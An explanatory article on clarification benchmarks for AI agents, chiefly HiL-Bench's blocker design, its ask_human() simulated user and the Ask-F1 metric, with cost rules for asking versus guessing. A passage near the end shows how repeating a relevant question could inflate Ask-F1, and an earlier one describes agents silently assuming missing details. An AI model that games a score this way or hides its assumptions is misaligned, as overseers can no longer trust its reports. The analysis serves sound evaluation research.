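# Benchmarks for when AI agents should ask clarifying questions, and the Ask-F1 metric

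## Why an agent's choice to ask or guess needs its own test

Clarification benchmarks measure what an AI agent does when a person gives it an underspecified request. A request is underspecified when information the agent needs to do what the person wants is missing, vague or contradictory. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over many steps, such as querying a database, editing a file or running tests. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompt and tools and limits the number of steps, such as SWE-agent, Claude Code or Codex.

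Suppose someone who works with motor-racing records asks an agent how many "quick pit stops" each team made last season. The database holds the length of every stop, so the query is easy to write, but nobody has said what counts as quick. Cut-offs of 22 and 25 seconds give different counts, yet both queries run without an error and return tables that look finished. The undefined term "quick pit stops" comes from *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), which introduced HiL-Bench, Scale AI's benchmark of tasks that each contain several such gaps.

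### Investigate, ask or assume

The agent can investigate. Perhaps a notes file defines "quick", or an old query shows the cut-off that the team used last year. This spares the person an interruption, but it takes time, and the definition may exist only in the person's head. Each failed search is also evidence that there is nothing to find. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, turn this into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that the information is somewhere in the records, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failures, the next search succeeds with probability

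*q(k)* = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21%, the third 14% and the fourth 8%.

The agent can ask the person, who probably knows the answer, but a question takes attention and the reply may be slow. Wang and colleagues imagine two Codex agents working for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout page and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped work and are waiting for that person to answer.

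Or the agent can assume 22 seconds and carry on. This is the fastest option, but if the agent does not mention the assumption in its final message, the person may never learn of it.

These options are easy to confuse from the outside, because a long investigation looks like diligence. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) separates them using DiscoBench, a set of web-research questions that agents answer through a chain of checkpoints, some of them deliberately ambiguous. At the ambiguous checkpoints, agents that guessed directly passed 56.5% of the time on average over nine models. Agents that searched at length and then guessed passed 51.9%, and agents that searched and then asked passed 93.4%. The last figure is partly due to the benchmark's design, because its simulated user has a clue written to settle each ambiguity. The gap between the two kinds of guessing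 is small, and a few of the figures behind the averages are based on fewer than 30 cases, but the extra searching did not improve the pass rate. Tao and colleagues interpret the repeated searches as a sign that the model had often already noticed several candidates but did not ask about them.

### The lucky guess

Most agent benchmarks check the final result, either by running hidden tests on the code or by comparing the query's output with a reference output. One agent might ask about the pit stops, learn that the cut-off is 22 seconds and write the query. Another might pick 22 seconds because it sounds about right. Both get the same mark because their outputs are identical. The second agent may well be wrong on the next request, but its score doesn't reflect that risk. This is Trinh and colleagues' central complaint against existing benchmarks. They also argue that rewarding only the result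 encourages developers to build agents that guess with confidence.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave coding agents shortened versions of real GitHub issues. One model, Qwen 3 Coder, correctly filled in key missing details from its internal knowledge, which they note may have inflated its score.

Pass@3, a common way of reporting results, is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of three runs. It smooths over bad runs and gives a fair idea of what a model can do, but it also makes lucky guesses count for more. An agent whose guess is right 30% of the time, independently in each run, will guess right at least once in three runs on about 66% of tasks (1 − 0.7³). Pass@3 is therefore safe for testing an agent's choice to ask or guess only on tasks where guessing almost never works, which is why HiL-Bench accepts a task only if reference models that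 can't ask solve it at most 5% of the time.

A benchmark could instead mark a lucky guess as a failure. *ClarQ-LLM* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this. In its example, a customer orders "a garlic bread and a pizza", and an agent that guesses the exact order correctly still fails, on the grounds that guesswork cannot be relied on next time. The paper also contains a decent defence of guessing. Someone who asks a chatbot about "the source of the Nile" might mean the board game of that name, but describing the river serves most people faster. Guessing is fine there because a wrong guess takes one sentence to correct, whereas an agent that has worked for an hour from the wrong cut-off has wasted that hour.

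### A simple cost rule

That suggests a rule. Ask when the chance that the guess is wrong, multiplied by the cost of the error, exceeds the cost of the question. Say the agent has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong cut-off, a wrong choice means 60 minutes of rework, and the person needs 5 minutes to answer. The expected loss from guessing is 0.30 × 60 = 18 minutes. That is more than 5, so the agent should ask. With the same two costs, asking stays worthwhile until the chance of error falls to 1 in 12. (Decision theorists know the left-hand side, the expected gain from learning the truth before acting, as the expected value of perfect information.)

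The same arithmetic applies to searching for the answer. If the agent would otherwise ask, a search is worthwhile when its chance of success times the time a question takes exceeds the time the search takes. With the falling odds above, suppose a question takes 5 minutes and each search takes one. The first search saves an expected 1.5 minutes and the second about 1.07, so both save more time than they take. The third would save only 0.68, so the agent should search twice and then ask if it still has no answer.

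The rule assumes that the answer removes the error, but people misremember, misread the question or reply "whatever you think best". *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) calculates how this changes the decision. A robot has failed to lift an object and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. Measured in retries, the loss is 1 for a correct repair, 11 for a wrong one and 3 for a question. If answers were always right, asking would bring a total loss of 4, and the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis is right less than 70% of the time. With a simulated person who is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%, that threshold drops to about 59%. A robot that is right 40% of the time should still ask (an expected loss of 5.4 against 7.0 for acting), while one that is right 80% of the time should act (3.0 against 4.8 for asking).

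The rule still works when the person is unreliable, but with a different threshold. Its inputs are harder to obtain. Pathak and Krishna point out that the chance of error depends on the agent, so one that reads sensor data badly should ask even when the data contains the information it needs. Agents may also be poor judges of how well they read the data. Across the six open vision-language models in that study, stated confidence barely predicted whether a diagnosis was right.

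Questions also vary in how much they burden the user. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing details, varied this burden by telling the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the user was waiting for questions in a live session, busy but available, or doing high-stakes work and not to be disturbed unnecessarily. The benefit per question rose when the user's time was described as more valuable, which suggests that the agent asked more selectively. The robot models' rate of asking did not respond to a fourfold change in the burden of a question.

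People seem to follow the rule loosely. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked 120 participants to imagine instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets, and to rate how likely they were to ask which one. Ratings were about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale when there was some uncertainty than when there was only one cabinet, but they did not rise further from low to high uncertainty. Making the possible mistake more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer instead of opening the wrong cabinet, raised ratings by four or five points. Both effects run in the direction the rule predicts, but people who ask whenever they have any doubt are hardly multiplying the chance of a mistake by its severity.

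### What a fair test needs

To score the choice, a benchmark has to give the agent someone to ask. Human volunteers are slow, expensive and inconsistent between runs, so nearly all of this work uses a simulated user, a language model or program that holds the missing facts and answers in place of a person. In Ambig-SWE, the simulated user is GPT-4o with the full text of the original issue. It may use only what that text contains, and otherwise replies that it does not have the information. In ClarQ-LLM, the simulated user must repeat the original human's wording whenever it gives a needed fact, so that every agent receives the same information. Simulated users are patient, instantly available and usually right. Vijayvargiya and colleagues concede that theirs may be more cooperative than real people, and Tao and colleagues concede something similar about noise and unpredictability. Scores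 from these tests probably overstate how much an agent would gain by asking a distracted colleague.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the agent may have failed to ask or may lack the skill to do the task at all. To distinguish these, the full-information condition gives the same agent the same task with every missing answer supplied at the start. Ambig-SWE compares three settings built from 500 GitHub issues. In the Full setting, the agent sees the complete issue; in Hidden, it sees a vague summary and cannot ask questions; in Interaction, it sees the summary and can question the simulated user. With interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full performance and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. However, the prompt in this experiment made interaction compulsory, because the models otherwise rarely asked anything. The percentages therefore measure how well a model uses answers, and provide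 little evidence of whether it would have asked for them.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with clear-task controls, fully specified tasks mixed in to see whether the agent asks needlessly. Each agent received either the complete issue or the summary, at random, and the prompts varied in how strongly they encouraged questions. The table shows results for three of the six models.

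| Model and prompt | Asked although the issue was complete | Failed to ask when details were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong encouragement | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong encouragement | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any prompt | 0% | 100% |

Llama asked about nearly everything, including the controls, so it looks like the best of the three when judged on the summaries alone. Qwen 3 Coder asked too rarely, but it would have scored perfectly on a benchmark made only of clear tasks. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are no guide to current agents, but testing on only one kind of task can still mislead in the same way.

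### From ranking questions to asking while working

Early research on machine-generated clarifying questions studied what to ask and assumed that a question was needed. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, collected about 77,000 posts from the StackExchange help forums, each with a clarifying question and its answer, and trained a neural network to rank ten candidate questions per post. They valued a question by how useful the post would be with each possible answer added, weighted by how likely that answer was. For a post about configuring environment variables, "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question, while asking the make of the wifi card is a bad one. In conversational search, Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019) released Qulac with *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*. It has more than 10,000 question-and-answer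 pairs for vague queries such as "dinosaur", and they found that one ideally chosen question improved the precision of the top search result by over 170%. Its successor ClariQ, introduced by Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020) in *ConvAI3*, also tested when to ask, by having systems rate each request's need for clarification from 1 to 4. *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation* (2022), which used both datasets to build a simulated user, notes that ClariQ also included non-ambiguous topics. This makes ClariQ an early example of a benchmark with clear-task controls.

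With the arrival of large language models, attention moved to whether models could detect ambiguity. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *CLAMBER*, assembled about 12,000 ambiguous and clear queries in eight categories, and found that models at the time recognised ambiguity poorly even with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. But each CLAMBER item is a single query, with no tools and no work in progress. ClarQ-LLM, from the same year, tested whole conversations, in which the best model gathered everything it needed in about 60% of tasks, against 85% for people. Ambig-SWE tested clarifying questions within real coding tasks. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, fault much of this work for grading isolated skills, when an assistant must also decide whether another question is worthwhile and when to stop. Trinh and colleagues object that earlier tasks usually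 had one gap, visible from the start, and that no earlier metric penalised over-asking. This is a little unfair, since ClarQ-LLM's tasks contain between two and six uncertainties and Ambig-SWE counted needless questions on complete issues. However, neither penalised an agent for asking needless questions on a task that did require clarification.

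## How HiL-Bench builds its tasks and answers questions

HiL-Bench takes fully specified tasks from existing benchmarks and removes parts of the specification. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 such tasks. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent changes the code of a large project to resolve a reported issue. The other half come from BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark where the agent turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. Each task contains three to five blockers, which are pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that the agent must resolve to complete the task correctly.

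### From a complete task to an incomplete one

The question about quick pit stops is one of the SQL tasks. Besides the question, the agent has an SQLite database, files that describe its tables and columns, and a searchable store of business information. An annotator who knows the field can edit any of these, including the data, to create a blocker like the undefined "quick".

In a software task, the annotator edits the problem statement, the codebase or both. The source tasks suit this because, as *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) explains, people had already expanded each description to include every detail needed to pass the tests. An annotator who deletes one of those details or makes it vague therefore knows exactly what the right answer is. The builders also squash the project's commit history so that the agent cannot look up an earlier version. They avoided the older SWE-bench Verified because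 frontier models have memorised many of its problems, and a model that remembers the original task may not need to ask about the missing detail.

The edited task must still read like a request someone would really send, so annotators may not leave a visible gap such as "[REDACTED]" or "TODO". Independent auditors then review each task in five or six rounds and return or discard any that fail. Automated checks confirm that the reference solution works. In SQL tasks, the reference query must also return at least one row, because otherwise any wrong query that returned nothing would count as correct.

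The 300 tasks contain 1,131 blockers, or about 3.8 per task. Scale AI has published 200 of the tasks and keeps 100 private to test models on tasks they cannot have seen in training. Both sets are half software and half SQL. The table gives the split by type.

| Type of blocker | All tasks | Software | SQL | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | 38% | 45% | A query must select "overcrowded" schools, but nothing defines the term |
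| Ambiguous request | 36% | 30% | 41% | Code must handle one part of a version string "appropriately", which could mean removing it, normalising it or passing it on |
| Contradictory information | 22% | 31% | 13% | A question asks about northern California schools but names southern ones |

The types overlap, so the percentages are best treated as rough. Elfeki and colleagues count "quick pit stops" as missing information and "early days of the platform" as ambiguous, although both phrases simply lack a cut-off. They also classify a software task as ambiguous when it looks more like a contradiction. One requirement is that changes to a default country must update the screen, and another is that most such changes must be ignored once the component has loaded.

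### What qualifies as a blocker

A blocker is rejected unless it meets all seven criteria. The realism criterion requires that the gap could plausibly arise at work, which rules out, for example, a standard library function that an annotator has renamed for no reason. The closely related non-contrived criterion requires the gap to come from what the task is already about. Without it, an agent could lose marks for not asking about a requirement that no reasonable engineer would have thought of.

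Criticality excludes trivial questions from the count. Auditors ask whether a solution delivered without the answer would be wrong or unusable, or would only need a little polish. Whether an error message should include a warning emoji does not qualify. Objectivity means that each blocker must have a single exact answer, such as "Use |via| with no spaces" rather than "Use an appropriate separator". With the vaguer answer, two agents could ask the same question, choose different separators and get different marks. Independence means that the answer to one blocker must not give away another. Otherwise, an agent could resolve two gaps after noticing only one.

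The "vast search space" criterion is meant to prevent guessing. A missing value must come from a range too large for the agent to work through within its step limit. An exact timeout in milliseconds qualifies, as does a hex colour code, of which there are about 16.8 million. Three retries or port 8080 would not qualify, because experienced developers use those values by default and could guess them.

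The same criterion is much weaker for ambiguous and contradictory blockers. It requires only that there be several plausible readings and no basis for choosing between them. If there are two readings, a random guess is right half the time, so a task needs several blockers to make guessing unlikely to succeed. An agent that guesses on four such blockers has a 1 in 16 chance of getting them all right.

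The "no contamination" rule prevents the agent from finding a blocker's answer by searching. Only the blocker registry, a hidden list of each task's blockers and their answers, may contain the answer, and the agent must not be able to infer it from the repository, the problem statement, the tests, the schema descriptions, the business information or the database. In the search formula from the previous section, *p*, the probability that the records hold the information, is therefore zero for every blocker. The agent isn't told this, and the same records define many other terms. Asking about one of those terms counts against the agent, so it still has to look before it asks, and the difficulty is recognising when to stop looking.

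### Failing without help and succeeding with it

Auditors can misjudge what a model is able to guess, so the builders also run agents on each task in two automated checks. The necessity check removes the ask_human() tool, which agents normally use to question the simulated user. Without it, reference models must solve the task at most 5% of the time. The sufficiency check uses the full-information condition, in which at least one model must nearly always succeed.

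The paper requires a pass rate approaching 90%, with some leniency for the limits of current models, while Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the page that hosts the leaderboard, sets the threshold at 85% or more. The difference may have no practical effect. If the builders ran each task three times, as they did for their reported results, both thresholds would require three successes out of three. With 20 runs, 17 successes would meet the leaderboard page's threshold but arguably not the paper's.

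The leaderboard page also calls the blockers "the only real obstacle" in these tasks, while the paper calls them the main one. The paper's wording is safer, because a task qualifies if just one model solves it. Even with full information, three of the four models in the paper failed more than a quarter of the software tasks.

The necessity check applies to the whole task, so it can't establish that each blocker is hard to guess. An agent that guessed each of four blockers correctly 47% of the time, independently, would solve the task in about 4.9% of runs (0.47⁴), and the task would pass the check. The evidence that individual blockers are hard to guess is therefore mostly the auditors' judgement. This matters for blocker recall, the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve, because an agent that correctly guesses an easy blocker instead of asking about it gets a lower recall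 score.

The check also covers only the reference models. Of SWE-Bench Pro's 1,865 problems, 731 are public, so a newer model could have trained on the original text of a task. It might then fill in a deleted requirement from memory and appear to have guessed well. Ruling this out would require repeating the check without ask_human() for each new model.

### The blocker registry

Once a task has passed, the registry connects it to the simulated user. Elfeki and colleagues write each entry as a tuple, *b* = (*id*, *t*, *d*, *r*, *Q*). The table shows a possible entry for the pit-stop blocker. The blocker's type is real, but the rest of the right-hand column is invented.

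| Field | Contents | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| *id* | A unique identifier | pit-stop-duration |
| *t* | The type of blocker | Missing information |
| *d* | A description of the gap that does not reveal the answer | The request concerns quick pit stops, but no maximum duration is defined |
| *r* | The resolution, meaning the exact value or clarification | A pit stop is quick if it lasts less than 22 seconds |
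| *Q* | Trigger questions, which are different ways an agent might ask | "What is the longest pit stop that counts as quick?" "How many seconds is the cut-off for a quick pit stop?" |

The resolution must be precise enough for a program to check that the agent followed it. Each trigger question must make sense by itself, so "What does that mean?" is not allowed. It must be about the gap, not a neighbouring issue, and must not mention hidden tests, deliberate edits or the benchmark. These rules keep the trigger questions close to what an agent would ask if it believed the task was ordinary work. When the system rejects too many good questions on a task, the builders add more phrasings to the entries for that task.

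### How ask_human() decides what to answer

The agent calls ask_human() with one text question. The tool uses Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model that Elfeki and colleagues keep frozen (never update). The model only compares the agent's question with the descriptions and trigger questions in the registry to decide whether the question targets one of the blockers. If it does, the tool returns that blocker's resolution word for word. If not, the tool returns "irrelevant question".

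This is more rigid than the simulated user in Ambig-SWE, which answers in its own words. The rigidity ensures that every agent that asks a good question receives the same answer, no reply leaks a detail by accident, and anyone can rerun the test years later with the same model. Llama also judges whether each question is relevant, which is necessary for scoring. These judgments can be wrong, since Llama usually but not always agrees with human annotators.

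Three rules cover the borderline cases. One is that Llama should reject a question that raises the right general topic but doesn't identify the specific missing information. An agent learns nothing by asking "What are the requirements for this query?" or whether there is anything else it should know. Without this rule, one broad question could reveal everything in the registry.

A question that only partly overlaps with a blocker counts if a helpful person would naturally give the answer in reply. For example, "Does a 24-second stop count as quick?" is literally a yes-or-no question, but most people would reply with the cut-off, so it should count.

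If a question touches several blockers, the tool answers at most one of them, whichever the question targets most directly. Suppose the request also leaves the season unclear, and the agent asks, "What counts as quick, and which season do you want?" The tool resolves only one of these, so the agent has to notice that half of its question went unanswered and ask again. Elfeki and colleagues adopted this rule to keep the blockers independent, but it works against combining questions in one message, a habit that many people would welcome in a colleague. Someone in the middle of other work might well prefer one message with four questions to four separate interruptions.

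An agent gets the same reply, "irrelevant question", whether it asked about something unimportant, something it could have looked up, or a real blocker that it described too broadly. In the version-string example from the table of blocker types, an agent that asks "How should I handle version strings?" might get this reply and reasonably conclude that there is no gap there. A person would more likely have replied "Which part of them?" Recall therefore depends partly on whether the agent tries a narrower question after a rejection, not only on whether it noticed the gap.

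### Gaps that appear during the work

Elfeki and colleagues regard progressive discovery as the main difference between HiL-Bench and earlier clarification benchmarks. In this design, most gaps in a task become visible only after the agent has begun work. In one SQL task, for example, the agent has to find schools, players or other records by "overall" rating, but the database has seven rating columns with similar labels, which the agent can't tell from the request.

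The paper describes the blocker but not the kind of record involved. The agent finds the blocker when it opens the schema, and can then ask which column to use or pick one and carry on. It may run into more blockers later, so an agent that asks all its questions before starting is likely to miss most of them.

To test this, Elfeki and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the SQL tasks with only the request and ask_human(), so it couldn't inspect the schema, read the business information or run a query. Its blocker recall fell from 61% to 11%. (Another version of the paper gives the starting figure as 63%.) SQL tasks have four blockers on average, so the model went from resolving about 2.4 per task to about 0.4. The drop was smallest for contradictory blockers, because the conflicting statements often both appear in the request.

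That is a large effect, so it is hard to argue that the model could have found most SQL blockers by reading the request carefully. But Scale AI's announcement, *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), goes too far in stating that the gaps "aren't visible from the prompt alone", because some of them are. The experiment also covered only SQL, where 13% of blockers are contradictions. In the software tasks 31% are, and some of those are conflicts between two lines of the same specification. For instance, one specification has a line in favour of keeping the attribution in referral links and another in favour of stripping it out. An agent could spot that before opening any files, so the same experiment on software tasks might well show a smaller drop.

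Taking away the tools hides the gaps, but it also affects the agent's questions. An agent that has never seen the database cannot name a column, so its questions are likely to be broader, and ask_human() rejects broad questions. Some blockers are also partly visible without the tools. The words "quick pit stops" are in the request from the start, so an agent could ask about them immediately, but it cannot tell whether the business information already defines them. Some of the fall in recall may therefore come from overly broad questions, or from the model's reluctance to ask about a term it could not look up.

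### Always a gap and always an answer

Every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers, so the agent always needs to ask questions. The benchmark penalises irrelevant questions, but it doesn't test whether an agent would refrain from asking any when a request is already complete. An agent trained on these tasks could learn to assume that every request is missing information.

Other studies have included control tasks that need no clarification. *CONTRA* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in code generation, used 419 underspecified tasks and 80 complete ones, and reported how often coding harnesses asked anything on the complete ones. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) pairs each blocked task with the feasible task it was made from. HiL-Bench's builders already have a full-information version of every task, so to add a similar control they would only need to run those versions with ask_human()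 available and count the questions.

Like other simulated users, the one behind ask_human() replies immediately, and its answers are exact. HiL-Bench therefore does not test whether an agent notices a partial answer and follows it up. In planning tasks in *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026), real people's replies to an incorrect plan omitted the fact needed to correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an uncalibrated simulated user. HiL-Bench also does not test what an agent does when the person has not yet decided, because its objectivity criterion excludes such questions.

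Finally, the system prompt tells the agent that a knowledgeable human collaborator is available through ask_human(), and instructs it to use the tool for information it cannot find in the environment. The comparison between models is fair because they all get the same instruction, but the instruction itself can change behaviour a great deal. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial harnesses, first with the default settings and then with a custom question tool and stronger guidance. When the guidance said that the agent must ask and would fail otherwise, Codex went from 0.5 questions per run to 4.7, while Claude Code asked only 0.9 more. Some of the default harnesses strongly discouraged questions once the agent had moved from planning to implementation, which is when progressive discovery reveals most of the gaps.

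## How Ask-F1 is calculated and what it rewards

For each call to ask_human(), HiL-Bench records whether Llama judged the question relevant and which blocker, if any, the reply resolved. Elfeki and colleagues turn this record into two percentages and then combine them:

Question precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

Blocker recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

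Precision falls when the agent asks about things that don't matter or that it could have looked up. Recall falls when it overlooks a blocker or guesses the answer. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is closer to the lower number than an ordinary average would be.

### Three agents and five blockers

Suppose a task has five blockers. One agent asks nothing, another asks two good questions and stops, and a third asks 50 questions and resolves four blockers. The third agent is Elfeki and colleagues' example of over-asking.

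| Agent | Blockers resolved | Precision | Recall | Arithmetic mean | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 of 5 | Undefined | 0% | Undefined | 0% |
| Asks 2 questions | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% | 70% | 57.1% |
| Asks 50 questions | 4 of 5 | 8% | 80% | 44% | 14.5% |

An arithmetic mean would give the third agent 44%, ranking it above an agent that asks five questions and resolves two blockers. That agent has 40% precision and 40% recall, so either kind of mean gives it 40%. Few people would prefer the agent that asks 46 useless questions. The harmonic mean gives the third agent a far lower score, because the harmonic mean of two positive numbers is always less than twice the smaller one. With 8% precision, its Ask-F1 stays below 16% however many blockers it resolves.

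The silent agent asks no questions, so its precision is zero divided by zero. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, note that the ordinary F1 score has the same problem and that rewriting it in terms of counts solves it. The count version gives the silent agent 0%, which seems right for a task with five blockers. An arithmetic mean would depend on an arbitrary choice of value for the precision. If the scorer set it to 100% because the agent had asked no bad questions, the silent agent would score 50%, more than the agent that resolved four blockers.

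### The short form and the price of one more question

The count version is also easier to work with. Let *n* be the number of questions, *k* the number of blockers and *m* the number of hits, meaning questions that resolve a blocker. As ask_human() answers at most one blocker per question, *m* hits resolve *m* blockers, provided the agent never gets the same answer twice. Precision is then *m*/*n* and recall is *m*/*k*. The harmonic mean is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, *n*/*m* + *k*/*m*, so

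Ask-F1 = 2*m* / (*n* + *k*).

For the agent with 50 questions, this is 8/55, or 14.5%. F1 originated in information retrieval, the study of document search. *Evaluation*, a chapter of C. J. van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information Retrieval* (1979), measures the mismatch between the set of documents a system retrieves and the set that is relevant. Subtracting that mismatch from 1 gives the same formula, twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. In Ask-F1, the sets are the questions the agent asked and the blockers it should have asked about.

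The short form shows when another question pays. Suppose the agent's next question has probability *p* of resolving a new blocker. The expected score after asking is 2(*m* + *p*)/(*n* + 1 + *k*). This is higher than the current score when

(*m* + *p*)(*n* + *k*) > *m*(*n* + *k* + 1),

which simplifies to *p* > *m*/(*n* + *k*). The right-hand side is half the current Ask-F1. One more question therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of a hit exceeds half the score so far.

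Lipton and colleagues proved the general version of this result for systems that sort items into two classes. To maximise F1, such a system should label as positive every item whose probability of being positive is at least half the best F1 it can achieve. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same threshold using calculus. The rule describes the behaviour that developers would favour if they chose prompts or models by Ask-F1, not a calculation that agents perform, since no agent sees its score while it works.

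The rule gives odd results for the three agents. The silent agent should ask any question that has some chance of a hit. The agent with two hits from two questions should ask a third only if its chance of a hit exceeds 28.6%, but the agent that has already asked 50 questions should ask another if the chance exceeds 7.3%. The rule therefore sets a lower threshold for the next question when an agent has made worse use of the person's time so far.

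Ask-F1 also doesn't account for how much time a mistake would waste. Under the rule from the first section, a question that takes 5 minutes is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 12 chance of preventing an hour's rework. If the rework would take only 10 minutes, the chance must exceed 1 in 2. After two hits from two questions, Ask-F1 discourages a question with a 20% chance of preventing the hour's rework, although asking would take 5 minutes and save 12 on average. It encourages one with a 40% chance of preventing the 10-minute rework, which would take 5 minutes and save only 4 on average. Lipton and colleagues draw the same contrast with ordinary decisions that weigh the harm from each kind of error, where the threshold depends only on those harms and not on how well the system has done elsewhere.

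### Giving recall more weight

Elfeki and colleagues justify equal weights by saying that "asking too much is just as costly as not asking enough". That may be true of some jobs, but they don't measure the harm done by either. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) notes that the relative importance of precision and recall must be based on considerations outside the formula.

The usual way to change the weights is the F-beta score, which van Rijsbergen designed for a user who considers recall β times as important as precision. Berry (2021), in a set of university lecture slides, writes it as

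Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall).

With β = 1 this is ordinary F1. "β times as important" means that a small gain in recall raises the score as much as an equal gain in precision when recall is β times precision. (Van Rijsbergen's chapter prints that ratio upside down, but the algebra gives recall over precision.)

*F-measure Maximizing Logistic Regression* (2019) gives a count version of the weighted score, and in the notation used here it becomes

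Fβ = (1 + β²)*m* / (*n* + β²*k*).

In the denominator of Fβ, a missed blocker counts β² times as much as a useless question. Ordinary Ask-F1 (β = 1) weighs the two equally, while with β = 2 one missed blocker counts as much as four useless questions. Raising β from 1 to 2 lowers the two-question agent's score from 57.1% to 45.5% and raises the 50-question agent's from 14.5% to 28.6%. An agent should now ask another question if the chance of a hit is above Fβ/(1 + β²), which is about 9% for the two-question agent. With β = 0.5, which might suit a surgeon's assistant in the middle of an operation, that agent's threshold would be 62%.

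This choice can change which model scores higher. In HiL-Bench's software tasks, GPT-5.4 had 52.3% precision and 27.0% recall, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 26.3% precision and 34.6% recall. GPT-5.4 leads on Ask-F1, by 35.6% to 29.9%, but with β = 2, Claude leads by 32.5% to 29.9%. Claude also solved more of these tasks, 9.4% against 1.3% on pass@3. A measure that favours recall is arguably the better guide to success when a task needs every blocker resolved.

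If missing a blocker causes an hour of rework and asking a question takes 5 minutes, that ratio would suggest a β² of about 12, or a β of about 3.5. But the same β applies to every blocker in the benchmark, so raising it increases the penalty for all missed blockers without making an irreversible database change count for more than a chart label.

### Repeated questions

The short form assumed that no question gets an answer the agent already has, but the published formula doesn't require this. It counts a question as relevant if it targets at least one blocker, even if an earlier question has resolved that blocker. Under a literal reading of the formula, repeating a relevant question raises precision and leaves recall unchanged.

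Repeating a relevant question could raise Ask-F1 substantially. Suppose the agent that asked 50 questions now repeats one of its relevant questions 50 times. It has asked 100 questions, of which 54 are relevant, so its precision rises from 8% to 54% while its recall stays at 80%. Its Ask-F1 rises from 14.5% to 64.5%, although it has learned nothing new and has doubled the interruptions. A scorer could prevent this by counting only questions that resolve a new blocker. Elfeki and colleagues clearly regard repeats as waste, since their training reward deducts points for them.

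The reported results suggest that repeated questions had little effect in practice. The SQL tasks had an average of 3.99 blockers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 59.2% of them, or 2.36 per task. Of the questions it asked, 35.6% were relevant. If each resolved blocker took one relevant question, the model asked 2.36 ÷ 0.356 = 6.6 questions per task, which matches the figure Elfeki and colleagues report. The same calculation reproduces all eight question counts they report, for four models in two domains. If the scorer had counted many repeats as relevant, the calculated counts would be too low, so either the agents seldom repeated questions or the scoring code ignored the repeats.

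### Pooling scores over many tasks

That match also suggests that Elfeki and colleagues use pooling, which means adding up the questions, hits and blockers from all tasks and calculating Ask-F1 once, rather than calculating it for each task and averaging the results. The question counts and the combined scores for software and SQL both fit this method.

Kimi K2.6 scored 22% on software and 52% on SQL, which average to 37%, but its reported combined score is 40%. Pooling the counts from both domains gives a figure that matches the reported score. On software, the model resolved 14% of the 533 blockers, about 75, with 55% precision, which implies about 136 questions. On SQL, it resolved 43% of the 598 blockers, about 257, with 65% precision, which implies about 396 questions. Together that makes 332 resolved blockers, 532 questions and 1,131 total blockers, so the pooled Ask-F1 is (2 × 332)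 / (532 + 1,131), or 40%. SQL counts for more in the pooled score because it has more blockers and the model asked more questions there.

A third method averages precision and recall separately and then takes their harmonic mean, which gives 39% for Kimi K2.6. The three results are close here, but they may not be in other cases. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) shows that averaging F1 scores and taking the F1 of averages can give results that differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and can rank systems differently. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a system for detecting poor results in search and recommendation, reports an F1 of 0.831 when it pools all its search results and 0.597 when it averages over 21 queries.

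Pooling has an advantage for measuring clarification because it penalizes useless questions even in tasks where the agent resolves no blockers. Suppose an agent faces two tasks with four blockers each. It resolves all four in the first task with four questions, then asks 20 useless questions in the second. Its pooled Ask-F1 is 8/32, or 25%. If it had asked nothing in the second task, its pooled score would have been 8/12, or 67%. The average of the two task scores is 50% in both cases, because a task with no hits scores zero however many questions the agent asks.

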